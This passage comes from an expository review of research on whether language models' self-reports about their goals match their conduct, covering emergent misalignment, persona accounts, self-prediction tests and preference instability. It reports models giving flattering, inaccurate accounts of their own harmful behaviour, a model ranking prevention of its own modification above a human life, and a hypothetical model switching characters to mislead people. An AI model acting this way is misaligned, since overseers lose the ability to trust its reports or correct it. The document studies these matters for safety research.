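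On this view, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the network that produces it, much as a reader distinguishes Hamlet from Shakespeare. They are wary of attributing goals to the network but think it reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant.

Some of the evidence comes from odd things assistants say. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which makes sense if the Assistant draws on human characters. Other evidence comes from a 2025 study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, who found an internal pattern that grew stronger in models whose training had made them broadly harmful. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening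 it made the model behave better.

### Why statements and conduct should move together

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant. A model trained on a certain reply becomes more likely to play the sort of character who would give it. In the strictest version, which they think is somewhat too strong, this works like Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. For a malicious character and a helpful one,

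new odds of malicious = old odds × (chance the malicious one gives this reply ÷ chance the helpful one does).

In an invented example, a model starts with 2% of its weight on a malicious character and 98% on a helpful one. The malicious character gives bad medical advice 80% of the time and the helpful one 5% of the time, so each piece of bad advice in training multiplies the malicious character's odds by 16. Its share of the weight rises to about 25% after one piece of bad advice, 84% after two, and 99% after three.

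Suppose someone asks the model whether it is dangerous. If the malicious character answers yes 70% of the time and the helpful one 1%, the model would answer yes about 2% of the time before the training and about 69% after it. It would also insult people more often, for the same reason. None of the three examples involved insults or self-description.

If a model's reports and actions share one source, changing its conduct should change its reports, even if nobody trains it on reports. If training makes the character more reckless than the developers intended, its reports should become more reckless too. The two-histories argument predicts neither effect, because it allows that a model could learn bad habits and still describe itself favorably.

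Statements should also influence conduct, and Marks and colleagues cite a case of this. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so.

### Models trained to misbehave, then asked about themselves

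In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own later answers. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models trained on examples of risky decisions or insecure computer code could describe the habit they had learned, even though the training data never described it. The same year, Betley and others reported that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated topics, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

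Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff combined the two lines of work in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (February 2026). They trained copies of three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then retrained the same copies on correct answers or secure code.

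The study measured conduct, intentions and self-assessment at each stage. For conduct, another model scored the worst of ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts. For intentions, the models chose between harmless and harmful options in imagined situations. For self-assessment, the models rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. They also rated themselves indirectly, by choosing which of two languages to answer an unrelated question in, where each language stood for a trait. All scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1, and before any training the models were close to 0.

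| Measure | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conduct | .71 | .43 | .39 | .24 |
| Harmful intentions | .92 | .09 | .19 | .05 |
| Self-assessed harmfulness | .62 | .14 | .36 | .23 |

The models' reports got worse when their conduct did and improved again after retraining, although neither kind of training included self-descriptions. This result is the best evidence for the character account, which predicts it.

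The trivia results may have a simpler explanation, though. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly may call itself harmful because that is the wrong answer, and call itself harmless again once it has learned to answer correctly. The code models' results are harder to explain this way. Their reports changed less, but their conduct also changed less.

The trivia models' self-reports also recovered faster than their behavior. Their self-assessed harmfulness fell by about three-quarters, but their actual harmfulness fell by only about two-fifths. The largest model recovered almost completely, from .80 to .18, so most of the lag was in the two smaller models, which ended up describing themselves as much safer than they were.

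Vaugrante and colleagues found a correlation of .79 between self-assessment and behavior across 15 versions of the models, while Contreras found only .09 across 25 ordinary models. The two results are compatible because Vaugrante's team deliberately made some of their models much worse than others. Someone who can tell a child's weight from an adult's by eye may still be unable to rank twenty adults by weight. A model's report may therefore reveal a drastic change in its character and still be of little use for comparing two normal assistants. The .79 figure is also less certain than it looks, because the 15 versions came from only three original models.

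### Bad conduct with a good self-description

Two months later, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested the idea on more kinds of bad training in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained copies of one Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data and counted how many of 350 questions drew at least one clearly harmful reply in ten attempts. They also showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked which it resembled more.

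| Training data | Questions with a harmful reply | Chose the badly behaved system |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The first three models fit the character account well. The other three behaved badly but always picked the good description. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own replies beside a substitute, it identified 97% of its harmless replies as its own but only 14% of its harmful ones. A Llama model showed a similar but less extreme split.

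The split depends partly on how the question was asked. On the rating scales, the three models that chose the good description scored between .28 and .41 for misalignment, compared with .04 for the original model. Vaugrante and colleagues' insecure-code models scored about the same as these three. So the three models' reports did shift, but not enough to change their choice between two extreme descriptions.

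A defender of the character account can say that some bad characters lie. Suppose the invented model's 2% of malicious weight had been split equally between a character who admits to being dangerous and one who always claims to be trustworthy. Bad medical advice raises the odds of both by the same factor, so after three examples the model would call itself dangerous only about 35% of the time. A character who slips security holes into code without mentioning them may well be one who lies. But this defense makes the account much harder to refute, because true and false reports can now both count as evidence for a single character.

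Marks and colleagues expect a lying Assistant to have internal patterns like those that appear when the model reads about human deceivers. Researchers could test the lying-character explanation by looking for these patterns while a misbehaving model describes itself as good. If the patterns were missing, the explanation would be much less convincing.

Weckauff and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity, though it did not test for deception. The pattern that separated harmful from harmless replies was nearly at right angles to the one that separated bad self-assessments from good ones, much as Kocielnik and colleagues found for risk-taking. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that this may be how a model's conduct can change while its self-report stays the same. But the patterns were also nearly at right angles in the models whose reports matched their conduct,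 so this cannot explain why reports and conduct matched in some models and not in others.

A third possibility is that harmful training damages the model's ability to play any character well. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models from four families answer questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful training, the models' answers became more all-or-nothing, and the same character's answers to the same question became less stable. If so, a contradictory self-description is a sign of confusion, and it may be a mistake to ask which character the model has become.

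### Habits too small to belong to a character

Weckauff and colleagues also point out that a model can give a true report about itself without inspecting itself. If training has made the Assistant malicious, the model can be right just by describing a malicious assistant. The character account therefore predicts accurate reports of traits that fit a recognisable type of person, but gives little reason to expect them for narrow habits that don't.

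Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Some copies learned from example recipes and others from rewards for leaving the ingredients out. With either method, the share of dishes for which the model left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%.

The model's reports did not come to match its behavior. Agarwal asked the model which ingredients a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. On average, the original model named 0.48 of the five, the copies trained on examples named 0.16, and the copies trained on rewards named 0.07. Adding 20 examples of the model correctly describing its rule did not help.

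The model had apparently learned to avoid naming the five banned ingredients whoever was cooking, rather than learning a rule about itself. Before training, 93% of its descriptions of what a professional chef would use included at least one of them. That fell to 36% after training with examples and 14% after training with rewards. When Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use, its answers correctly predicted whether each banned ingredient would appear in its recipes 87.8% of the time, against 77.4% for a guess based on how often it usually left each one out. This may not show self-knowledge, because listing the ingredients for a dish is very close to writing the recipe.

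Other evidence suggests that a model's ability to describe itself is often specific to a task. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to describe a learned habit by training a very small add-on to the network. The models represented this ability separately for different tasks, whereas a single character with a view of itself would probably use some of the same machinery for all of them. However, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found in *Strangers to Themselves* that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, which favours the character account.

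### Values from training and values from instructions

A model can express a value because of its training or because someone has told it to. If these two kinds of expression used entirely different internal components, a single character would be a poor description of both. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind *The Personality Illusion*) compared them in several models, using ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, achievement and benevolence.

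The researchers collected replies to real users' questions, with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value. For each value and condition, they averaged the model's internal activity over replies that expressed the value and subtracted the average over replies that did not. Each difference is a vector, a pattern of numbers for steering the model towards that value.

The two vectors for a value overlapped. To find out how much the overlap mattered, the researchers removed from each vector the part that pointed the same way as the other. With **u** for the vector from unprompted replies and **p** for the one from instructed replies, what remains of **u** is

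**u** − ((**u** · **p**) ÷ (**p** · **p**)) **p**,

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If **u** were (3, 1) and **p** were (4, 0), the remainder would be (0, 1).

They then added the vectors while one of the Qwen models answered Schwartz's six-point questionnaire. The full unprompted vector raised the score for its value by 1.74 points on average, and its remainder raised it by only 0.47. The instructed vector raised the score by 2.21 points, and its remainder by 1.62. So most of the unprompted vector's effect came from components that the model also uses when following instructions, while much less of the instructed vector's effect came from shared components. The part specific to instructions seems to be largely a general tendency to comply, since it also made models obey requests that had nothing to do with values. The part specific to unprompted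 values made replies more varied.

The comparison doesn't directly test whether reports and conduct share a source, because neither of the two sources of values it compares is a report. The effects of the unprompted vectors are closer to such a test. These vectors came from ordinary replies, but they changed both questionnaire answers and the advice the model gave in dilemmas. Vectors for power made one model seek more power and break more rules in a text-based game, and vectors for benevolence had the opposite effect. Kocielnik and colleagues' patterns from people's descriptions, by contrast, changed questionnaire answers but not how the model played.

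The questionnaire effect is probably overstated, because the researchers chose where in the network to add the vectors based on which location had the largest effect on that questionnaire. The difference between the two studies may also come from their tasks. Giving advice and playing a text game both involve writing about values, while the decisions in Kocielnik and colleagues' games were about how much risk to take.

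### False self-images and several characters

Even if one character produces both a model's reports and its actions, the reports may be wrong. People sincerely misjudge themselves, and a model that imitates people could do the same. Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When they gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought about concealing a secret goal, it gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. They think it extremely implausible that training rewarded any such goal. The paperclip report came from a familiar character and probably matched nothing in the model's conduct.

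A model may also play more than one character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the system misleads people although neither character does. A model could presumably do the same with goals, by playing a modest, principled assistant when someone asks about its values and a more ruthless one during a long task. The system's statements about its goals would then not match its conduct, even though each character's statements matched that character's own conduct.

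Some people instead picture the network itself as an alien creature that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues currently see little sign of this, because models mostly go back to predicting text when the input does not look like a conversation, but they report some exceptions. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of instructions for making anthrax, outside any conversation, it always changed the subject. They also gave it an unfinished user message that promised it a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. It completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

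In its summary, *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the account covers an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or will stay accurate. Marks and colleagues think much heavier post-training would give models more opportunity to learn goals that belong to no character, although they had not noticed the account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew a lot. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* doubts that personas will keep much more powerful systems safe, but still accepts that they explain why bad behaviour trained in one narrow area spreads to others.

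### A system that reasons about its goals

The experiments so far asked models for quick answers about themselves. Some alignment researchers are more concerned with systems that might reason at length about what their goals are. Developers train such systems to break a task into steps and keep track of what each step is for. A system comparing products might reason that it is sorting reviews to find the fake ones, and that it needs to find those because the user wants a recommendation. It could then consider why it does what users want. It has no definite answer to look up, because its most basic goals exist only as tendencies in the network.

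The question is natural, and it is useful because a system that misunderstands its goals will pursue them badly. Training on long tasks makes a system less likely to drop the user's goal halfway, but probably only to about the degree those tasks required.

Such reasoning could bring reports and conduct together. The system might conclude that its goal is to be helpful and honest, as it has always said, and check its later choices against that. If it can store memories, it could record the conclusion and guard against drifting from it. But it might instead notice that its choices imply something else, for example that it goes along with whatever text it has read most recently, or that it has hundreds of small habits that no single goal explains. It could then change its conduct, change its description of itself, or leave both alone.

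If the character account is right, we have some reason to expect an AI system's values to survive reflection. The Assistant would be the one reflecting, and a kind person who thinks hard about their values usually stays kind. But people's sympathy and need for approval persist whatever they conclude, and language models may have nothing comparable to hold their values steady. Reflection also raises unusual questions, such as what being helpful would require of a system that ran a whole company, and training may have included nothing like them.

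Mahajan and colleagues have probably come closest to a test so far, by giving models their own stated rankings of values as instructions, with little success. But the models only read the rankings and weren't asked to work out whether the rankings were true.

In Thrash and colleagues' study, scores for implicit and self-attributed motives agreed better in people who were sensitive to bodily states, but not in those who simply thought about themselves a lot. Bodily states give people evidence about themselves besides their own opinion. For an AI system, the equivalent might be a record of its past choices. A system that consulted only its self-description would probably repeat it with more confidence.

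## The case that models have little of their own to report

When a chatbot says it would never give in to a pushy user, it may be repeating what its developers rewarded, or describing the character it plays. It may also be guessing how AI assistants generally behave and stating the guess in the first person. A language model has read a great deal about AI assistants, so it could answer questions about its own conduct as someone can describe a dentist's working day without having met the dentist. Most of what it reported about its goals would then be equally true of any other assistant, and the report would neither reveal the system's own goals nor express a separate set of motives.

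Blandfort and Pawar published the strongest evidence for this view in September 2026. Other researchers' results suggest the more radical conclusion that many models have no stable preferences to report.

### Asking a model to predict itself

Blandfort and Pawar tested self-knowledge by measuring how often a model did something in a range of conditions and asking the model to predict how often it would do it in each one. In their sycophancy test, the model answered exam questions, and a user then claimed that a different answer was right. Each exam subject was one condition, and the model's rate was the share of its correct answers that it abandoned. To predict this rate, the model read a description of the situation and estimated how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

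The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions. A model that gives in more often about law than about physics scores well if it predicts that difference, even when all its percentages are too low. If it predicts the same percentage for every subject, it scores zero.

Four of the other eight evaluations covered demographic bias in decisions about loans and jobs, accuracy on exam questions, lying under pressure, and using a forbidden tool under pressure. In another, an exam offered the most points for an answer the model believed to be wrong. Two had the model act as an airline's customer-service agent and counted how often it broke the airline's rules and how often it passed the customer to a human. The last used scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die when its goals are threatened. Blandfort and Pawar tested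 six small and mid-sized models and three larger ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the larger ones with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes twelve entries.

A low score could mean that the model does not know itself, or that the measured rates are mostly noise. Suppose a model's true rates of giving in average 30% and vary between subjects with a standard deviation of .15, and researchers estimate each rate from 20 questions. Chance then adds an error with a standard deviation of

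√(.3 × .7 ÷ 20) ≈ .102.

The reliability of the measured rates is .15² ÷ (.15² + .102²) ≈ .68, so even a perfect predictor would correlate with them at only √.68 ≈ .83. Blandfort and Pawar call this maximum the noise ceiling. They left out every combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below .71, and those in which the model's behaviour never varied.

They also estimated how much of a model's reliable behaviour is its own. If *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the ceiling, the model's own share is

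1 − (*r* ÷ *c*)².

For example, a correlation of .6 with a ceiling of .8 gives a share of 44%. The share was about 97% for breaking the airline's rules but only about 4% for exam accuracy, because the models did poorly on the same subjects. So in some evaluations, each model had plenty of its own behavior to report.

### Taking the model out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar's most important control was to ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model's behaviour.

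| What the models saw | Asked about themselves | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 | .10 |
| The exact test questions | .24 | .28 | .35 |

When models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. The predictions improved when the models saw the exact questions, but answers about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour just as well, and other models' answers predicted it better. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated at .53 with the behaviour of the model under test.

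Comparing one model's answers with an average of several is slightly unfair, because averaging removes random error. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared models one at a time. If a model were inspecting itself, its answers should match its own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour. When the models saw the exact questions, their answers correlated at .27 with their own behaviour and at .25 with that of other models.

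Models also showed no special ability to use their own records. After seeing its measured rates in some conditions, a model scored .19 at predicting its rates in the others. Claude Sonnet 4 scored .28 from the same records, though it may simply be a better forecaster. In another test, each model read its own record and those of five other models, and predicted itself about as well as it predicted them (.24 and .25).

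These results don't rule out a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the average behaviour of other models, a model's predictions from the exact questions still added a correlation of .12, mainly for demographic bias and sycophancy. This could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. On the two airline evaluations, questions about the model itself gave higher correlations than questions about AI agents in general (.11 against −.09, and .22 against .02), but each model's correlation depends on only seven conditions. The larger models' self-reports were not reliably better than the smaller models', although the range of plausible values includes an improvement of up to .17.

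Researchers disagree about whether models have *privileged access*, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model to predict their own behaviour and, with the same kind of data, each other's. Training improved the predictions, but each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

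*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite. It measured how much a model's explanations of its answers help another model predict the first model's behavior. The model's own explanations helped more than those from outside models that saw only its inputs and outputs, even when the outside models were stronger. In models that reason before answering, this advantage might come from their private reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, had it too.

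A model explaining one answer may draw on whatever produced that answer, but to report a rate across many situations, it would have to add up its behavior across them. This difference could reconcile *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with Blandfort and Pawar. It would also fit Freedman and Toni's finding that models name the most important reason for a choice much more often than chance. It does not explain why *Would this change your answer?* found no advantage, since the predictions in that paper also concerned particular prompts.

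### A flattering answer

Asking a model about itself did change its answers in one way. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The table gives the models' errors, calculated as the predicted rate minus the measured rate. The differences come from unrounded figures.

| Evaluation | Asked about themselves | Asked about AI agents in general | Difference |
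|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | −.02 | +.31 | −.32 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | −.33 | −.17 | −.17 |
| Lying under pressure | −.34 | −.19 | −.14 |
| Giving in to a pushy user | −.08 | +.05 | −.13 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −.42 | −.35 | −.06 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −.12 | −.05 | −.06 |
| Exam accuracy | −.08 | −.15 | +.07 |

Models also rated themselves higher on exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, so they were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves. But a flattering answer can be the more accurate one. When an exam rewarded wrong answers, the models were nearly right about themselves on average and much too pessimistic about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after scoring the main test and present it as a description, not a confirmed prediction.

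Köllner and Schultheiss expected a similar reluctance in people, who may not want to admit to a power motive, but their data gave this idea little support. Survey researchers can ask embarrassing questions indirectly by showing people a list of actions and asking only how many they would take, so nobody has to admit to a particular one. Only some people's lists include the sensitive action, and researchers estimate how common it is from the difference in the counts. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on the six smaller models, and the answers did not predict the models' behaviour. If the models were hiding accurate knowledge of their conduct, this method did not reveal it.

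Describing the behaviour more explicitly made the denials stronger. One Gemini model, asked about the exam that rewarded wrong answers, estimated an average rate of .75 from a vague description of the behaviour. Its estimate fell to zero when it was told plainly that the behaviour was picking the wrong answer for points.

The models may also have understood the two questions differently. In a follow-up with the smaller models, 72% of the answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar think that models answer "would you" with a statement of policy and the general question with a forecast. A person who says "I would never drive drunk" may likewise be stating a resolution rather than estimating how often they would do it.

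This matters for goal reports because "I try to be honest" is closer to a resolution than to a forecast, and people can sincerely hold an aim they often fail to meet. In their closest test of a goal report, Blandfort and Pawar named two values that conflicted in a situation and asked the model how often it would put one first. The answers predicted its behaviour at only .09. An aim so weakly connected to behaviour would not be an operative goal, even if it were sincere.

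### Training a model on its own record

Nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for describing its own habits accurately, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models to do it. They measured how often each model said yes to different groups of yes-or-no questions about behaviour, drawn from a large set. They then showed the model sample questions from a group, asked how many times out of 100 it would say yes to questions like these, and trained it to answer with its measured rate.

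The test used a quantity that differs a lot between models: how much more often a model agrees with a statement about behaviour when agreeing means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". On 40 question categories left out of training, the correlation between predicted and measured values rose from .46 to .93 for a Llama model and from −.17 to .72 for a DeepSeek model. The other two models also improved.

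However, the training also changed how the models answered the questions. A model can therefore learn a description of itself that was accurate before training but is out of date afterwards. After training, a Qwen model's predictions correlated at .95 with its old behaviour and .85 with its new behaviour. By contrast, the Llama model's predictions fitted its new behaviour (.93) better than its old behaviour (.74), even though its behaviour changed most.

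The improvement was also narrow. After training, a Gemma model's reports about demographic bias predicted its conduct better, by .41. But the average behaviour of other models also predicted Gemma's behaviour better, by .12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. The remaining gain of .29 may be real self-knowledge. The corresponding gains in the other three models were between .07 and .14, and the gains did not carry over consistently to sycophancy or exam accuracy.

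Blandfort and Pawar then trained models on 30,000 examples to predict a property of their next answer, such as its second word. The Llama model's accuracy on new categories of prompt rose from 46% to 74%, but its ability to predict its own behavior in the evaluations hardly changed, from .18 to .19.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason, which they present as interpretation. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the answer it will give, so training only has to connect that information to a report. But a model's tendency across many situations does not appear in its activity at any one moment, so training can only add memorised facts about it. If they are right, a system that could look up a record of its past conduct might describe itself accurately without special access to its own internal activity, as another model could with the same record.

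### Individual answers from people

People's questionnaire answers, by contrast, contain information about the individual. In Brunstein and Hoyer's experiment, students' questionnaire scores helped predict who carried on after being told they were falling behind others. If the students had all answered from a shared idea of what students are like, their scores would have been roughly the same and could not have predicted who carried on.

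Contreras's study is a closer match to the research on people than Blandfort and Pawar's test, because it compared models with one another rather than comparing situations for one model. It found almost no relation between the models' self-descriptions and their replies.

Blandfort and Pawar cite a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people, too, often explain their behaviour with common beliefs about what makes people act, rather than by observing their own thinking. But people also remember what they did last year, and friends and teachers tell them how they differ from others. Most chatbots learn about assistants from text and, unless they have a memory feature, begin each conversation with no record of previous ones.

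The generic-report view does not easily explain why the models that Vaugrante and colleagues trained to misbehave described themselves in worse terms afterwards, since the training contained no self-descriptions. The training might have changed the models' picture of AI assistants in general. Something similar happened to Agarwal's recipe model, which stopped naming butter and garlic no matter who was cooking. Asking a misbehaving model about other AI systems as well as itself would help settle whether this is the explanation. If it described itself as dangerous and AI systems in general as safe, its report would contain something specific to itself.

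### Preferences that change with the task

Blandfort and Pawar's results show that models describe their habits badly, not that they lack stable ones. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, question whether models have stable habits at all. Earlier researchers had given models many choices between two outcomes and concluded that the larger models have coherent values, which stay the same when the question is reworded or translated. Trhlik and colleagues had models make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also when given only the question. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in all.

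In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. A model's choices differed reliably between one task and another in 37% of 300 comparisons, while chance would produce about 5%. For one large Llama model, changing the task made a difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 3 of 30.

In the second experiment the models chose between 50 outcomes, including saving a life in a particular region, receiving money, and preventing their own shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues converted the choices into scores, with zero for "no change". The overall order of the outcomes was nearly the same across tasks (average rank correlation .96). But 61% of the outcomes changed rank reliably between at least two tasks, and the trade-offs between outcomes changed too.

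The researchers measured a trade-off by dividing one outcome's score by another's. In an invented example, a model answering the plain question scores a cured disease at 1.2 and a sum of money at 0.6, so the cure is worth twice as much. When the model writes a Reddit post, the scores are 1.5 and 0.3, so the cure is worth five times as much, and the trade-off has changed by a factor of 2.5. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest.

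That figure makes preferences look less stable than they are, because it compares the two most extreme of five results, and random error can only widen the gap between them. Comparing the tasks two at a time gives a typical factor of 1.55. Ratios also vary widely when the denominator is close to zero. Still, some of the changes affect choices that safety researchers care about. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a modification of the AI itself above preventing one death in a given region for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the script, and for none in the other three versions.

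Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only five contexts, in English, and that later training may change how sensitive models are to the task. They also did not determine whether a model's preferences had changed or only its guess about what the user expected. They correctly say this does not affect their conclusion that measured preferences depend on context, but the distinction matters a great deal to whether models have stable goals. A speechwriter for two politicians can argue for different policies without changing her own views, and a model writing a Reddit post may similarly choose whatever suits Reddit.

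### Preferences that change with the question

The way researchers ask can also create a preference where a model has none. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers to their general questions about values, models gave one of the two between 48% and 100% of the time. A model that always gave these answers stated no ranking, but forcing it to choose would still produce one. These answers do not prove indifference, since "it depends" is a reasonable answer to whether truthfulness or privacy matters more.

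*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether models' judgments about items and prices fit a single set of dollar values. The results depended on the model and on how the researchers asked. The paper notes that people are inconsistent too, and that a question's wording affects how much they say they would pay. It therefore recommends giving people and models the same test to see whether models are less consistent than the people whose judgments they might replace. Without that comparison, inconsistent answers are weak evidence that models, unlike people, lack preferences.

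### Several rankings in one model

Inconsistent choices can also come from several consistent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, borrow this idea from the study of elections. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

The model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Its combined choices are circular, although each ranking is consistent on its own.

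A model with one ranking and random errors would not produce such a circle, except by chance. In standard theories of noisy choice, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Chawla and colleagues checked seven AI models for violations of this rule. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two cities was larger, and which of two radioactive isotopes lasted longer. In nearly every case, the violations were too large to be chance, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options constant. One OpenAI model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

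The researchers then estimated how many rankings best explained each model's choices. For the car dilemmas, the estimates ranged from one for a Gemma model to almost five for a DeepSeek model. However, it also took almost five rankings to explain one model's choices about which city was larger. That question has a correct answer, so the extra rankings may reflect patchy knowledge as well as conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues say only that models choose *as if* they had several rankings. In simulations, their method became less accurate when the true number of rankings was five.

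If they are right, a model can have stable dispositions even though its overall preferences look incoherent. Trhlik and colleagues' results fit this, because the changes they found were systematic. All five models favoured countries in the Global South more when they wrote the script, and countries in the Global North more when they answered the plain question. Researchers who study people also expect motives to depend on the situation. The effort of Brunstein and Hoyer's students depended on the feedback they got, but nobody concludes from this that they had no achievement motive.

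But the students' enjoyment of a challenge is useful to researchers because it predicts what the students will do in new situations. There is little evidence of anything as general in models. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the descriptions of their own evaluations, and measured how the models behaved in these scenarios. This behaviour only weakly predicted what the models did in the original tests (.14 on average), except in the evaluation involving blackmail and leaks (.56). The average is probably low partly because the new scenarios put less pressure on the models than the originals did. These studies also record what models choose or do, not how hard they work to get a particular outcome.

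If a model ranks options differently in different situations, an accurate report of its preferences would have to name the situation, as in "when I write for Reddit, I tend to favour this". A model that uses three conflicting rankings equally often has no overall preference to report, even if each ranking is perfectly stable. For such a model, "it depends" may be the most accurate answer.

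## Can a picture-story test measure a language model's motives?

Nobody has yet established an indirect test of motives for language models. Picture stories are the obvious candidate, because models write fluently and many now accept images. Three groups tried them in 2025 and 2026. Two used cards from the Thematic Apperception Test, the 1930s set of ambiguous pictures that the picture-story exercise developed from. The third made new pictures in the same style.

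### Three attempts

The earliest of the three is a 2025 study by Kundu and Goswami, *AI Through the Human Lens*. They showed 30 of the 31 cards to two models, GPT-4o and QvQ 72B, and asked what had led up to the scene, what the characters felt and thought, and how it ended. They scored the stories with a clinical scale known as SCORS-G. It rates a story on eight dimensions, usually from 1 (disturbed) to 7 (healthy):

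- how complex the characters are
- the emotional tone
- how much the characters care about relationships
- how much they care about moral standards
- how well the story explains why people act as they do
- how the characters handle aggression
- their self-esteem
- how coherent their identity is

GPT-4o's scores ranged from 1 to 6, while QvQ mostly got 3s and 4s. Kundu and Goswami described these as distinct psychological profiles and had a third model write a "psychological report" on them. They give no figures for how well the automated scores agreed with human ones, or how similar a model's scores would be if it wrote the stories again.

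Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026), in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, were much more careful. They gave seven of the original cards to 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Each model wrote three stories per card for each of three wordings of the instruction, 63 in all, with a new conversation for each story.

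Four models then scored the stories. Dzega and colleagues tested these scorers on 90 stories that human experts had already rated. The models' scores differed from the experts' by about 0.6 points on average on the seven-point scale, and their rankings of the stories correlated with the experts' at .60 to .68. When a model scored the same stories again, its two rankings correlated at .81 to .89. These figures show that models can apply the scale fairly well to stories whose scores are known. However, the study did not compare the scores with anything else the story-writing models did, so it provides no evidence about whether a story's score reflects anything about the model that wrote it.

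The results look more like those of an ability test than a motive test. Larger and newer models generally scored higher, from 5.1 for a Llama 3.2 model to 6.7 for GPT-5, though GPT-4o-mini (5.9) scored slightly above GPT-4.1 (5.8). The models did best on explaining why people act and on complex characters, two dimensions on which people's scores correlate with intelligence. Two of the four models used as scorers, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also had the highest scores in their own model families, so they may have favoured their own stories, although the other two scorers did not do especially well.

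In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested characters that a model plays. The model received a written profile of either one of 15 anime characters or one of 15 people with a known level of depression and suicide risk. It stayed in character while it wrote stories about eight pictures, described ten inkblots and completed 20 sentences. A second model scored the responses, and a further step turned the scores into a diagnosis. The researchers ran these last two steps with three small models.

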